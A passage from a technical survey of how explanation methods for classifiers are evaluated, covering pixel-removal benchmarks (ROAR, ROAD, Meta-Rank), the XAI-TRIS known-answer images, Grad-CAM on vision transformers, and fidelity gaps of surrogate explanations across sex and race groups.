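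Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ResNet-50 on three datasets of real photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They trained five networks from scratch for every combination of dataset, method and share of pixels removed. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did no better than a random ranking of the pixels or a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the image without using the network.

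Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random on all three datasets. Both compute an attribution for each of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these attributions, while VarGrad takes their variance. The best attribution to start from was the gradient on ImageNet and Food-101, and guided backpropagation on Birdsnap.

### ROAD: hiding the shape of the hole

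Retraining introduces a new fault, because the retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, the test blanks it out, and the retrained network uses the position of the blank to answer. Accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good attribution a bad score.

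Rong and colleagues measured this effect by training a network on the masks alone, meaning black-and-white maps of which pixels an attribution had selected. For one method the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent on the full images. They describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask, and I(a; b) is the amount of information a gives about b. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test ought to measure only the first term on the right, which is what the altered image reveals about the class once the mask is known. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third term can cancel the second only if the mask is hard to recover from the image. When the removed pixels are filled with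 a constant colour, the mask is easy to recover, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

Their remedy is to fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. The correlation between the two removal orders rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

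With this filling, retraining also made little difference to the rankings. The correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining, which cut the computing time by 99 percent, and named the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". They add that perfect agreement between the two removal orders might not be desirable, since an explanation method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

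### Meta-Rank: 26 test cases

Meta-Rank, a benchmark by Duan and colleagues, covers eight explanation methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, deconvolution (another gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass) and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by guided backpropagation.

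The six networks are all convolutional: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-b2 and DenseNet-121. The benchmark leaves out vision transformers because most of the methods don't directly apply to them. The four datasets are ImageNet, Food-101, Places-365 (scenes such as rooms and streets) and NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images).

The 26 test cases come from 13 pairs of network and dataset, each tested with both removal orders. The full grid would have 24 pairs, but EfficientNet and DenseNet, for example, appear only with the satellite images. For the main comparisons, the researchers used the complete part of the grid, which covers three networks (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19) on three datasets (all but Places-365). They ranked the eight methods in each case by the area under the accuracy curve, then computed Spearman correlations between the rankings and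 counted values above 0.8 as strong.

| What changed between the two rankings | Comparisons | Correlation above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

Only two correlations between networks were strong, and both were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one for each order of removing pixels. Some methods ranked very differently across networks or datasets. With the most relevant pixels removed first, relevance propagation came last for Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided backpropagation did very well for VGG-19 on ImageNet but was third from last for VGG-19 on Food-101.

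### What a correlation means with eight methods

These counts depend heavily on the threshold of 0.8. With eight methods, the Spearman formula simplifies to ρ = 1 − Σd²/84, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Suppose the methods rank A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H on one network and B, C, D, E, A, F, G, H on another. A drops four places, which adds 16 to the sum, and B, C, D and E each move up one place, which adds 4. The correlation is 1 − 20/84 = 0.76, which would not count as strong even though only A moved and the other seven methods stayed in the same order.

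A correlation below the threshold is therefore not evidence that two rankings are unrelated. If the rankings were random, a correlation of 0.64 or more would occur only about one time in twenty, and one above 0.8 about one time in ninety.

Eight methods are also a small sample. If they were chosen at random from all attribution methods, the usual approximation would give a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 0.96 around an observed correlation of 0.8, and about −0.2 to 0.9 around 0.6. These intervals mostly overlap. Duan and colleagues give no intervals, and their comparisons are not independent, because each ranking appears in several of them. The difference between 2 and 5 strong correlations out of 18 is too small to show that the choice of network matters more than the choice of dataset.

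### Why a ranking might change

The changes in ranking may be due to noise. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are, so two methods with nearly equal scores can swap places because of small random differences. In the ROAR experiments, for example, the best and worst of the three basic methods were only 3.6 to 5.2 points of accuracy apart, depending on the dataset, when 90 percent of pixels were removed.

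Duan and colleagues have some evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. They saved copies (checkpoints) of a ResNet-18 as it learned to classify the satellite images, and ranked the methods on each copy. The rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the data differed from the ranking after 200 by a single change. This suggests that the scores are reproducible when the network stays almost the same.

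This check is lenient, though, because checkpoints from one training run share the same starting weights. The updates also got smaller as training went on, so the later checkpoints may be nearly identical networks. Training the same design several times from different starting weights would show how much of the variation is due to chance. If the resulting rankings differed as much as the rankings of ResNet-18 and VGG-19 do, there would be no reason to attribute the difference between those two networks to architecture.

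Another possible reason is a flaw in the score, since removal scores depend on choices unrelated to the attribution. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that rankings are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists two more such choices: the size of the removed patches, and whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. Networks also differ in how they react to missing pixels, which alone can change a ranking.

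ROAR and ROAD also have this problem. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing pixels scattered at random with removing one random rectangle. Neither method uses any information about the network. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
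| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

The rectangle contains no information about the network, yet it would easily get the best score under ROAR, where lower accuracy is better. This is because a large missing block is harder to guess from the surrounding pixels than scattered missing pixels are.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attributions, which makes the selected pixels clump together. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about it, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. The rectangles show that clumping leads to a better score even when there is nothing to improve. Blurring may also help real attributions, as averaging helps with noisy measurements, if neighbouring pixels tend to matter together.

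This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Some of the two methods' large advantage may come from the shape of the regions they remove.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether ROAD would restore agreement. They applied it to ResNet-18 on the satellite images and Inception-v4 on Food-101, with both removal orders, and none of the correlations among the four rankings was above 0.8. They conclude that ROAD is not enough to make rankings consistent across settings. The conclusion is reasonable, but the test is small, and the two settings differ in both network and dataset. The result doesn't contradict the earlier paper, because Rong and colleagues reported correlations of about 0.6 as a success, and those would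 not count as strong here either.

The remaining possibility is that a method really does suit one network better than another, as integrated gradients did with Hao's hand-built LSTMs. This may be why relevance propagation fell to last place on Inception-v4, since its rules have to fit the layers of each design. Removal scores alone can't confirm this. That would require showing that the fall persists with other starting weights and other ways of filling in removed pixels, and preferably finding the layer where the method goes wrong.

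In all three cases, a ranking from one published experiment is weak evidence for choosing a method for a different network or dataset. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend computing the scores again for each application. They also found that different scores seem to measure different properties of an attribution, and Sarpong and Commey recommend using several scores and reporting where they disagree. Repeating the test on one's own data accounts for real differences between settings, but it doesn't correct a biased score.

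### One leaderboard

Duan and colleagues respond to the instability by combining all 26 rankings into one. For each pair of methods, they compute p, the share of test cases in which one ranks above the other, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). They then use these values from all the pairs to derive a score for each method.

| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
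| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| Relevance propagation | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Averaging prevents a method from ranking first just because its inventors happened to pick a favourable network, and it partly cancels out the accidents of single test cases. Deconvolution's last place is fairly robust because its score is far below the others.

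The order of the top two methods is much less certain. On this scale, the gap of 0.25 between them means that gradient times input should beat integrated gradients in about 56 percent of cases, or 15 out of 26. If the two methods were equally good, gradient times input would still win 15 or more of 26 cases by chance over a quarter of the time.

The average also depends on which cases it includes. Ten of the 26 use satellite images and only four use Places-365, so a method that suits satellite images has an advantage. Relevance propagation is in the middle of the leaderboard, so a developer with an Inception-v4 network would have to look at the individual results to learn that it can come last there. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) proposes that benchmarks of models report how much a model's score varies between explanation methods. It would also be useful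 for this leaderboard to report how much each method's score varies between networks and datasets.

Duan and colleagues expect that a more diverse set of cases will make the bias from removing pixels "more neutralized". This is plausible if the bias favours different methods in different cases, but averaging would not remove a bias that favours the same methods everywhere, such as a preference for blurry attributions.

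This kind of leaderboard also ranks methods only against each other, with no random ranking for comparison, so the best of the eight may still be poor. Integrated gradients comes second here, but under ROAR it did no better than random on any of the three datasets, two of which are also in Meta-Rank.

### XAI-TRIS: images with known relevant pixels

Known-answer tests avoid the choice of a filler because they don't remove anything. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built one for images, much as others had planted shortcuts in text. Each image has 64 × 64 grey pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

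- Linear: a T-shape near the top left means one class and an L-shape near the bottom right means the other. The shape is added to the background.
- Multiplicative: the positions are the same, but the shape weakens the background behind it instead of being added.
- Moving shapes: the T or L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- Exclusive or: both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match, so neither shape is informative without the other.

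Each task has three backgrounds: independent random pixels, smoothed noise in which nearby pixels are similar, and photographs from ImageNet. The researchers trained a small convolutional network, a network with four fully connected layers, and a linear model, which can solve only the linear task. They required at least 80 percent accuracy on new images, then explained correct predictions with 16 methods.

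One of their scores is the share of the attribution that falls on the shapes. Another is based on how far the attribution would have to move to match the shapes, so a highlight just outside a shape is penalized less than one in the opposite corner. For comparison, they also scored four maps that do not depend on the model: random values, the outputs of two edge filters, and the image itself.

No method was best in all the tasks. By the distance score, explanations were mostly worse with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise. In the moving-shapes and exclusive-or tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods. The outlines of the shapes are the sharpest edges in these images, so the filter suits this dataset even though it would be useless as an explanation in general. By a third score, the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie on the shapes,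 most methods beat the four maps in most settings.

Clark and colleagues attribute the poor results on smoothed backgrounds to suppressor variables, which are features that carry no information about the class by themselves but help a model cancel noise. Suppose a pixel on the shape has the value 1.3, of which 1 comes from the shape and 0.3 from the background. A pixel just outside the shape has the value 0.3, because the smoothed background is about the same there. The outside pixel is a suppressor because a network can subtract it from the first pixel to remove the background noise, leaving 1.

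*XAI-TRIS* counts any credit for that pixel as an error, although the network did use it and a faithful attribution should give it some. The benchmark therefore partly measures something other than faithfulness, and a method may score low on a smoothed background because it described the network correctly. Clark and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that people often expect an explanation to highlight features that are truly related to the outcome. A doctor who saw the outside pixel highlighted might wrongly conclude that this part of a scan shows signs of disease. That risk is a good reason to warn users about suppressors, but it hardly justifies calling the attribution wrong. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) adopts the stricter definition and tests methods in the presence of suppressors, using the same images and brain scans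 with artificial lesions.

A score can also wrongly penalise a correct attribution. A network may need only part of a shape, such as the corner that distinguishes a T from an L, and an attribution that highlights only that corner is then correct. Clark and colleagues chose scores that penalise such omissions lightly or not at all.

*XAI-TRIS* also found that networks that solved the same task could have very different explanations, crediting different parts of the shapes and different background pixels. The paper describes this as a risk, since a user who compared two networks' explanations might distrust both networks. But the networks may have learned to use different parts of the shapes and different suppressors, in which case their explanations should differ. The benchmark controls what is in the images but not what each network learns from them, so it can't separate differences between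 the networks from errors in the explanation methods.

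## Image explanations moved from convolutional networks to transformers

Meta-Rank covers only convolutional networks. Many image classifiers are now transformers, so a developer needs to know whether a method that did well on convolutional networks will also work on transformers. Grad-CAM is a useful test case because its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, but researchers apply it to both.

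### What Grad-CAM assumes

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, defined the heatmap L with two formulas:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the class score, Aᵏ is map number k in a late convolutional layer, i and j give a cell's position in the map, and Z is the number of cells. ReLU turns negative values into zero.

The formulas are easiest to justify for networks like ResNet-50, which average each final map and add up the averages with a weight wₖ for each map:

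y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ

The second version is a sum over cells, so each cell makes a separate contribution to the score. Suppose two maps have weights 2 and −1. Before the division by Z, a cell with the values 3 and 1 contributes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, and a cell with the values 1 and 4 contributes 2·1 − 1·4 = −2. Apart from its scale, the heatmap shows these contributions, with negative contributions set to zero.

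For the heatmap to be informative about the image, each cell must also mainly reflect the part of the image beneath it. Convolutions make this more likely because each one combines only neighbouring cells. The image region that affects a cell grows from layer to layer but stays centred on the cell.

### Class tokens, windows and linear attention

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches and adds a class token, an extra vector with no position in the image. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token. The final patch vectors have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM heatmap computed from them is blank.

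Researchers therefore apply Grad-CAM to an earlier point in the network, before the class token has collected its information from the patches. From there, the score is no longer a simple sum over cells, because it also depends on the class token's attention to each patch. The link between cells and image regions is also weaker. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that a token can draw on patches at any distance and need not keep describing its own patch.

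Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible ways to adapt Grad-CAM to ViT-B/16 alone, depending on the layer, the point within the layer and the choice of gradients. For one photograph of a terrier, some versions highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or a similar method on vision transformers. Of these, 58 percent cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, so readers often can't tell from "we used Grad-CAM" how the researchers made the heatmap.

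Many newer transformers have no class token and end in a grid of cells, as convolutional networks do. Swin computes attention within small windows, which it shifts between layers so that information can cross their edges. The windows limit how much distant regions mix, at least in the earlier layers, but they can leave traces in gradient-based heatmaps. The final grid is also coarse, with 7 × 7 cells that each cover 32 × 32 pixels.

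EfficientViT uses linear attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square. Every cell in its feature grid can draw on the whole image. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found that its final features varied less across the grid than Swin's, with a standard deviation of 0.29 times the mean, compared with 0.56. They argue that this makes Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place. However, they measured only 20 images, and mixing information across the whole image can't be the full explanation, since ViT-B/16 does this too and Grad-CAM works much better on it.

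Two methods that work directly with attention, attention rollout and AttnLRP, are undefined on the six newer transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested. Attention rollout needs a class token and its attention to every patch. AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers, has rules for standard attention but none for variants such as windowed and linear attention.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

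A benchmark from August 2026 applied 13 explanation methods to ResNet-50 and seven transformers, including one that combines attention with convolutions. Every network classified the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes the exact outline of the object. Eleven of the methods work on all eight networks.

The main localisation score was the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if its highest-ranked pixel lies inside the smallest rectangle that encloses the object. A second score measured the share of the attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. The table compares Grad-CAM with the gradient-based VarGrad.

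| Network | How it mixes information | Pointing, Grad-CAM | Pointing, VarGrad | Outline, Grad-CAM | Outline, VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Global attention, class token | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Windowed attention | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a coarser grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
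| MaxViT-S | Windows and a sparse global grid | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolutions and attention | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random | | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the pointing game, Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is worse than choosing a random point. The researchers ranked the eleven methods on each network and compared the rankings for every pair of networks. The mean rank correlation was 0.35, with a 95 percent interval of 0.21 to 0.48, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

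Nishankar and colleagues' conclusion that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers is too broad. Only 7 of the 28 pairs include the one convolutional network, and recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives a more specific result. Grad-CAM++, which appears in the table below, is a variant of Grad-CAM that gives each cell in a feature map its own weight.

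| Pairs of networks | All eleven methods | Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 pairs | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Neither network is an EfficientViT (15 pairs) | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| One network is an EfficientViT (12 pairs) | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

On the pointing game, ResNet-50's ranking of explanation methods agreed fairly well with those of most transformers, with a correlation of 0.82 for PVT-v2 and 0.73 for Swin-B. It did not agree with the rankings for the two EfficientViT networks, but removing Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ restored most of the agreement. The low average correlation is therefore mostly due to the failure of these two closely related methods on the EfficientViT networks, which are also closely related.

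An earlier benchmark points to the same exception. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) scored 17 methods on images and two kinds of 3D data. For each type of data, they used one transformer and two non-transformer networks, such as convolutional ones. They found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and between architectures. The exceptions between architectures were the Grad-CAM family and relevance propagation, which needed different rules on transformers. Their 20 scores did not include localisation, so the two benchmarks reached similar results about Grad-CAM using different measures.

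### A large box or an exact outline

A hit in the pointing game is easy because the box is usually large and central, covering 59 percent of the image on average. A heatmap that always peaked in the middle would score well without using the network, so Grad-CAM's perfect scores show only that its highest point always fell inside the box.

With the exact outline, those perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, and no method exceeds 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM also loses much of its lead. VarGrad beats it on three networks and ties with it on two. Grad-CAM still scores badly on EfficientViT-B2, where it puts 27 percent of the attribution on the object, compared with 18 percent for a random map.

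Nishankar and colleagues computed the outline score for only six methods, so it can't replace the full ranking. The score also penalises coarse heatmaps, because a cell of 32 × 32 pixels on the edge of a dog will include some background even if the network used only the dog.

A more serious problem is that localisation scores rest on the assumption that the network uses the object. They can therefore penalise a faithful attribution, as agreement with human highlights can. If a classifier recognises boats partly from the water around them, a faithful attribution will score worse against the boat's exact outline than against a box, which includes some of the water.

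Removal tests can reverse the verdict. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, compared nine methods on ViT-B/16 by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from an image, and by inserting them into a blank or blurred one. Grad-CAM came last on both tests:

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Pointing game | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
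| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.286 | 0.498 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.186 | 0.554 |

Grad-CAM had the best pointing-game score of any method on this architecture, while integrated gradients was barely better than a random point. This may be because the network relies on more than the object, or because deletion and insertion produce unfamiliar images, although Schinagl and colleagues averaged over three fillers to depend less on any one. The two studies may also have used different versions of Grad-CAM.

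### A faithfulness score that measured mostly noise

The benchmark tried to measure faithfulness directly, using a metric called faithfulness correlation. For each image, the metric replaces 224 random pixels and records the drop in the output and the sum of those pixels' attributions. It repeats this 20 times and computes the correlation between the drops and the sums. If the attributions are faithful, replacing pixels with a higher total attribution should cause a larger drop.

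The image has 50,176 pixels, so each repetition changes less than half a percent of them, which usually has little effect on the output. With only 20 repetitions, the correlation would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23 even if the falls and sums were unrelated. The median standard deviation in the benchmark was 0.234, so the results for single images look much like chance.

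Averaging over images did not produce a consistent ranking of the methods either. The averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085. Grad-CAM++ had the highest average of all on EfficientViT-B1, but its average was below zero on four other networks. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher across the networks, gave p = 0.57, meaning that differences at least this large would occur more than half the time if all the methods were equally good.

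The benchmark's processing may have added to the problem, because it converted all attributions to absolute values before scoring them. If replacing a pixel raises the output by 2, a method is correct to give that pixel −2. The conversion changes this to +2, which predicts that the output will fall, so the method loses credit for a correct answer.

This version of the test therefore can't separate the methods, and it provides little evidence about whether they are equally faithful. A second faithfulness score in the benchmark was inconclusive, with p = 0.055 after correction for multiple tests. It also changed sign for Grad-CAM, from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

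### Differences other than architecture

On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98 in the pointing game, where a gap of 0.01 is ten images out of 1,000. The benchmark used a single random seed, and methods that add noise, such as VarGrad, could score differently with another. Near-ties and noise could explain some of the changes in ranking, but they can't plausibly explain a fall from 0.98 to 0.55.

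It is less certain that attention caused the fall. The eight networks are public checkpoints with 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. The networks may also differ in how their developers trained them.

How a network is trained can affect its attributions a great deal, even when only the last layer's training changes. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept the rest of each network fixed and trained new final layers with two loss functions. The choice of loss consistently changed how well the attributions located objects, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

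They explain the effect with two final layers that always give the same probabilities. Suppose a network's raw scores for "dog" and "cat" are 5 and 2. If a change to the final layer adds 10 to both, the scores become 15 and 12, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference. Relevance propagation explains the raw score, so it also distributes the extra 10. The researchers' test image is a grid of photographs of different classes. With one final layer, 65.7 percent of the positive attribution fell on the correct photograph, and with the other, 11.9 percent did.

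Two checkpoints with the same architecture and predictions can therefore score very differently. To isolate the effect of linear attention, researchers would have to train otherwise similar networks with and without it, on the same data, with the same loss and from several starting points. They would also need more than one convolutional network and more than one dataset, since all 1,000 images come from ImageNet-S.

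### Stability depends on the network and the method

The benchmark also measured stability by adding slight noise to each image three times and recording the largest change in the heatmap, so lower scores are better. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 but 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few images account for much of the ViT-B/16 score. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst image scored 523.

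Grad-CAM++ calculates its weights by dividing by a sum. When that sum is close to zero, a tiny change in the image can change the heatmap completely. Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention makes near-zero sums more likely. This is plausible for ViT-B/16, where the gradients pass through an attention layer. On the other transformers, they applied the method to the final grid, after the last attention layer, so the type of attention can't affect the gradients in the same way.

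The software also affected the scores. Plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 scored 1.94 in the main experiment but 0.27 in the repeat, which used a different implementation and fewer images. Attention rollout was the most stable method on this network, at 0.09, but it scored only 0.64 in the pointing game because its heatmaps were nearly uniform.

In their July 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting ask instead which network has the most stable explanations. They trained three convolutional networks to classify chest X-rays, first adjusting only the final layer and then fine-tuning the whole network. They made heatmaps before and after the fine-tuning and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points,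 so that corrected mistakes wouldn't cause changes in the heatmaps.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, uses a separate gradient for every cell instead of an average. InceptionV3 looks the most stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Only these two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, although Elangovan and Ting describe the result as a complete reversal.

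InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM also depends heavily on how the researchers averaged the results. They gave rare diseases more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 53 percent of each score, though it makes up 4 percent of the test images. In a separate statistical comparison, they classify the gap of 0.019 between the top two networks under LayerCAM as negligible. DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ is larger in that comparison, at 0.127.

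The results still support their main point that a claim about a network's stability has to name the explanation method. On the same COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A hospital that checked the network with one method and then showed doctors heatmaps from the other would not know how stable those heatmaps were.

A low overlap is not necessarily a fault, however, because fine-tuning may lead the network to use different parts of the X-ray and still give the right diagnosis. The experiment can't show which of the two methods tracked such changes correctly, because nobody knows which parts of the X-rays the networks used before and after fine-tuning.

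## Surrogate explanations compared by sex and race in tabular data

The studies of text and image classifiers did not compare explanations between social groups. Such comparisons are easiest with tabular data, because each row usually describes one person and records their sex or race, information that a sentence or written explanation often lacks.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares surrogate explanations by sex and race. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a larger one. A global surrogate imitates the larger model for everyone, while a local surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, is fitted separately for each person and imitates the larger model only for inputs close to that person's.

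### Two fidelity gaps

Let F be the surrogate's fidelity over everyone, Fⱼ its fidelity for group j, and G the number of groups. Balagopalan and colleagues defined two gaps:

gap from average = maxⱼ (F − Fⱼ)

gap between groups = 2/(G(G − 1)) · Σ |Fⱼ − Fₖ|, summed over all pairs of groups

The first is how far the worst-served group falls below the average. The second is the average difference across all G(G − 1)/2 pairs of groups.

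The gap from average depends on the sizes of the groups. In the earlier lending example, fidelity is 95 percent for 900 men and 75 percent for 100 women, so the gap from average is 18 points and the gap between groups is 20. With 500 men and 500 women and the same fidelity for each group, overall fidelity would be 85 percent and the gap from average would be only 10 points, while the gap between groups would still be 20.

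### What a surrogate can hide about a model

An auditor who can't inspect a lending model might use a surrogate to check whether the model favours one group. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a theorem about how far the surrogate's parity gap can differ from the model's.

For each person, write the surrogate's output E as the model's output B plus a residual:

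E(xᵢ) = B(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Averaging over each group and subtracting one average from the other gives

parity gap of E − parity gap of B = mean ε in group 1 − mean ε in group 0.

Suppose the model approves 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0, a gap of 20 points. If the surrogate's mean residuals are −0.08 for group 1 and +0.04 for group 0, it approves 52 and 44 percent, a gap of 8 points. The gap shrinks by 12 points because the residuals differ by −0.08 − 0.04 = −0.12. The auditor would conclude that the model treats the groups much more equally than it does.

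The theorem follows from simple algebra and holds for any two models, although the paper presents it as a result about surrogates that closely imitate a model. The paper also checks the theorem on real data and finds a perfect correlation, which the algebra guarantees.

The residuals in the theorem have signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the theorem is only loosely linked to fidelity. Suppose the model approves 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0, and the surrogate wrongly refuses 10 percent of group 1 and wrongly approves 10 percent of group 0, relative to the model. Fidelity is 90 percent for both groups, but the surrogate approves 50 percent of each, so the parity gap disappears. If the surrogate instead made 10 errors in each direction per 100 people in group 1 and none in group 0, the fidelity gap would be 20 points, but the parity gap would be correct.

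### Results on four datasets

The experiment used four datasets that are common in research on fairness:

| Dataset | Model's task | People | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 sexes |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 races |
| Intensive care | Death in the unit | 21,139 | 2 sexes |
| Reoffending | New offence by a defendant | 6,150 | 2 races |

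On each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, without giving either model the protected feature. They explained both models with two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two global surrogates, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table gives the fidelity gap from average in percentage points, where fidelity is the share of decisions on which the explanation and the model agree.

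| Dataset | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | GAM, neural network | Tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law school | 2.0 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Intensive care | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On the law-school data, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average, while the gap on the intensive-care data was 0.8 points with the same type of model. LIME's gaps were larger for neural networks than for logistic regression on all four datasets. This is expected, because a linear surrogate can approximate a nearly linear model well for every group.

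The law-school result depends partly on how the researchers prepared the data. Since 95 percent of the students passed, a model trained on the unbalanced data predicts a pass for almost everyone, so they trained on equal numbers of passes and failures. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* reports in its appendix that without this balancing, LIME's gap between groups for the neural network falls from 12.2 to 2.9 points. A surrogate can match such a model nearly all the time by always predicting a pass, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the explanations are fairer. AUROC, a second measure of fidelity, is harder to inflate this way. It is the chance that the surrogate scores a random student whom the model predicts will pass above a random student whom it predicts will fail. By this measure, the decision tree's gap between groups rises from 5.8 to 21.7 points without balancing.

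The worst-served group is not always the minority. On Adult, LIME's explanations of the neural network were worse for men, who make up two thirds of the dataset. The gap between men and women was 20.6 points, three times the worse-served group's gap from average. With two groups, a group's gap from average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. The other group's share must therefore be a third, which matches women's share of the dataset.

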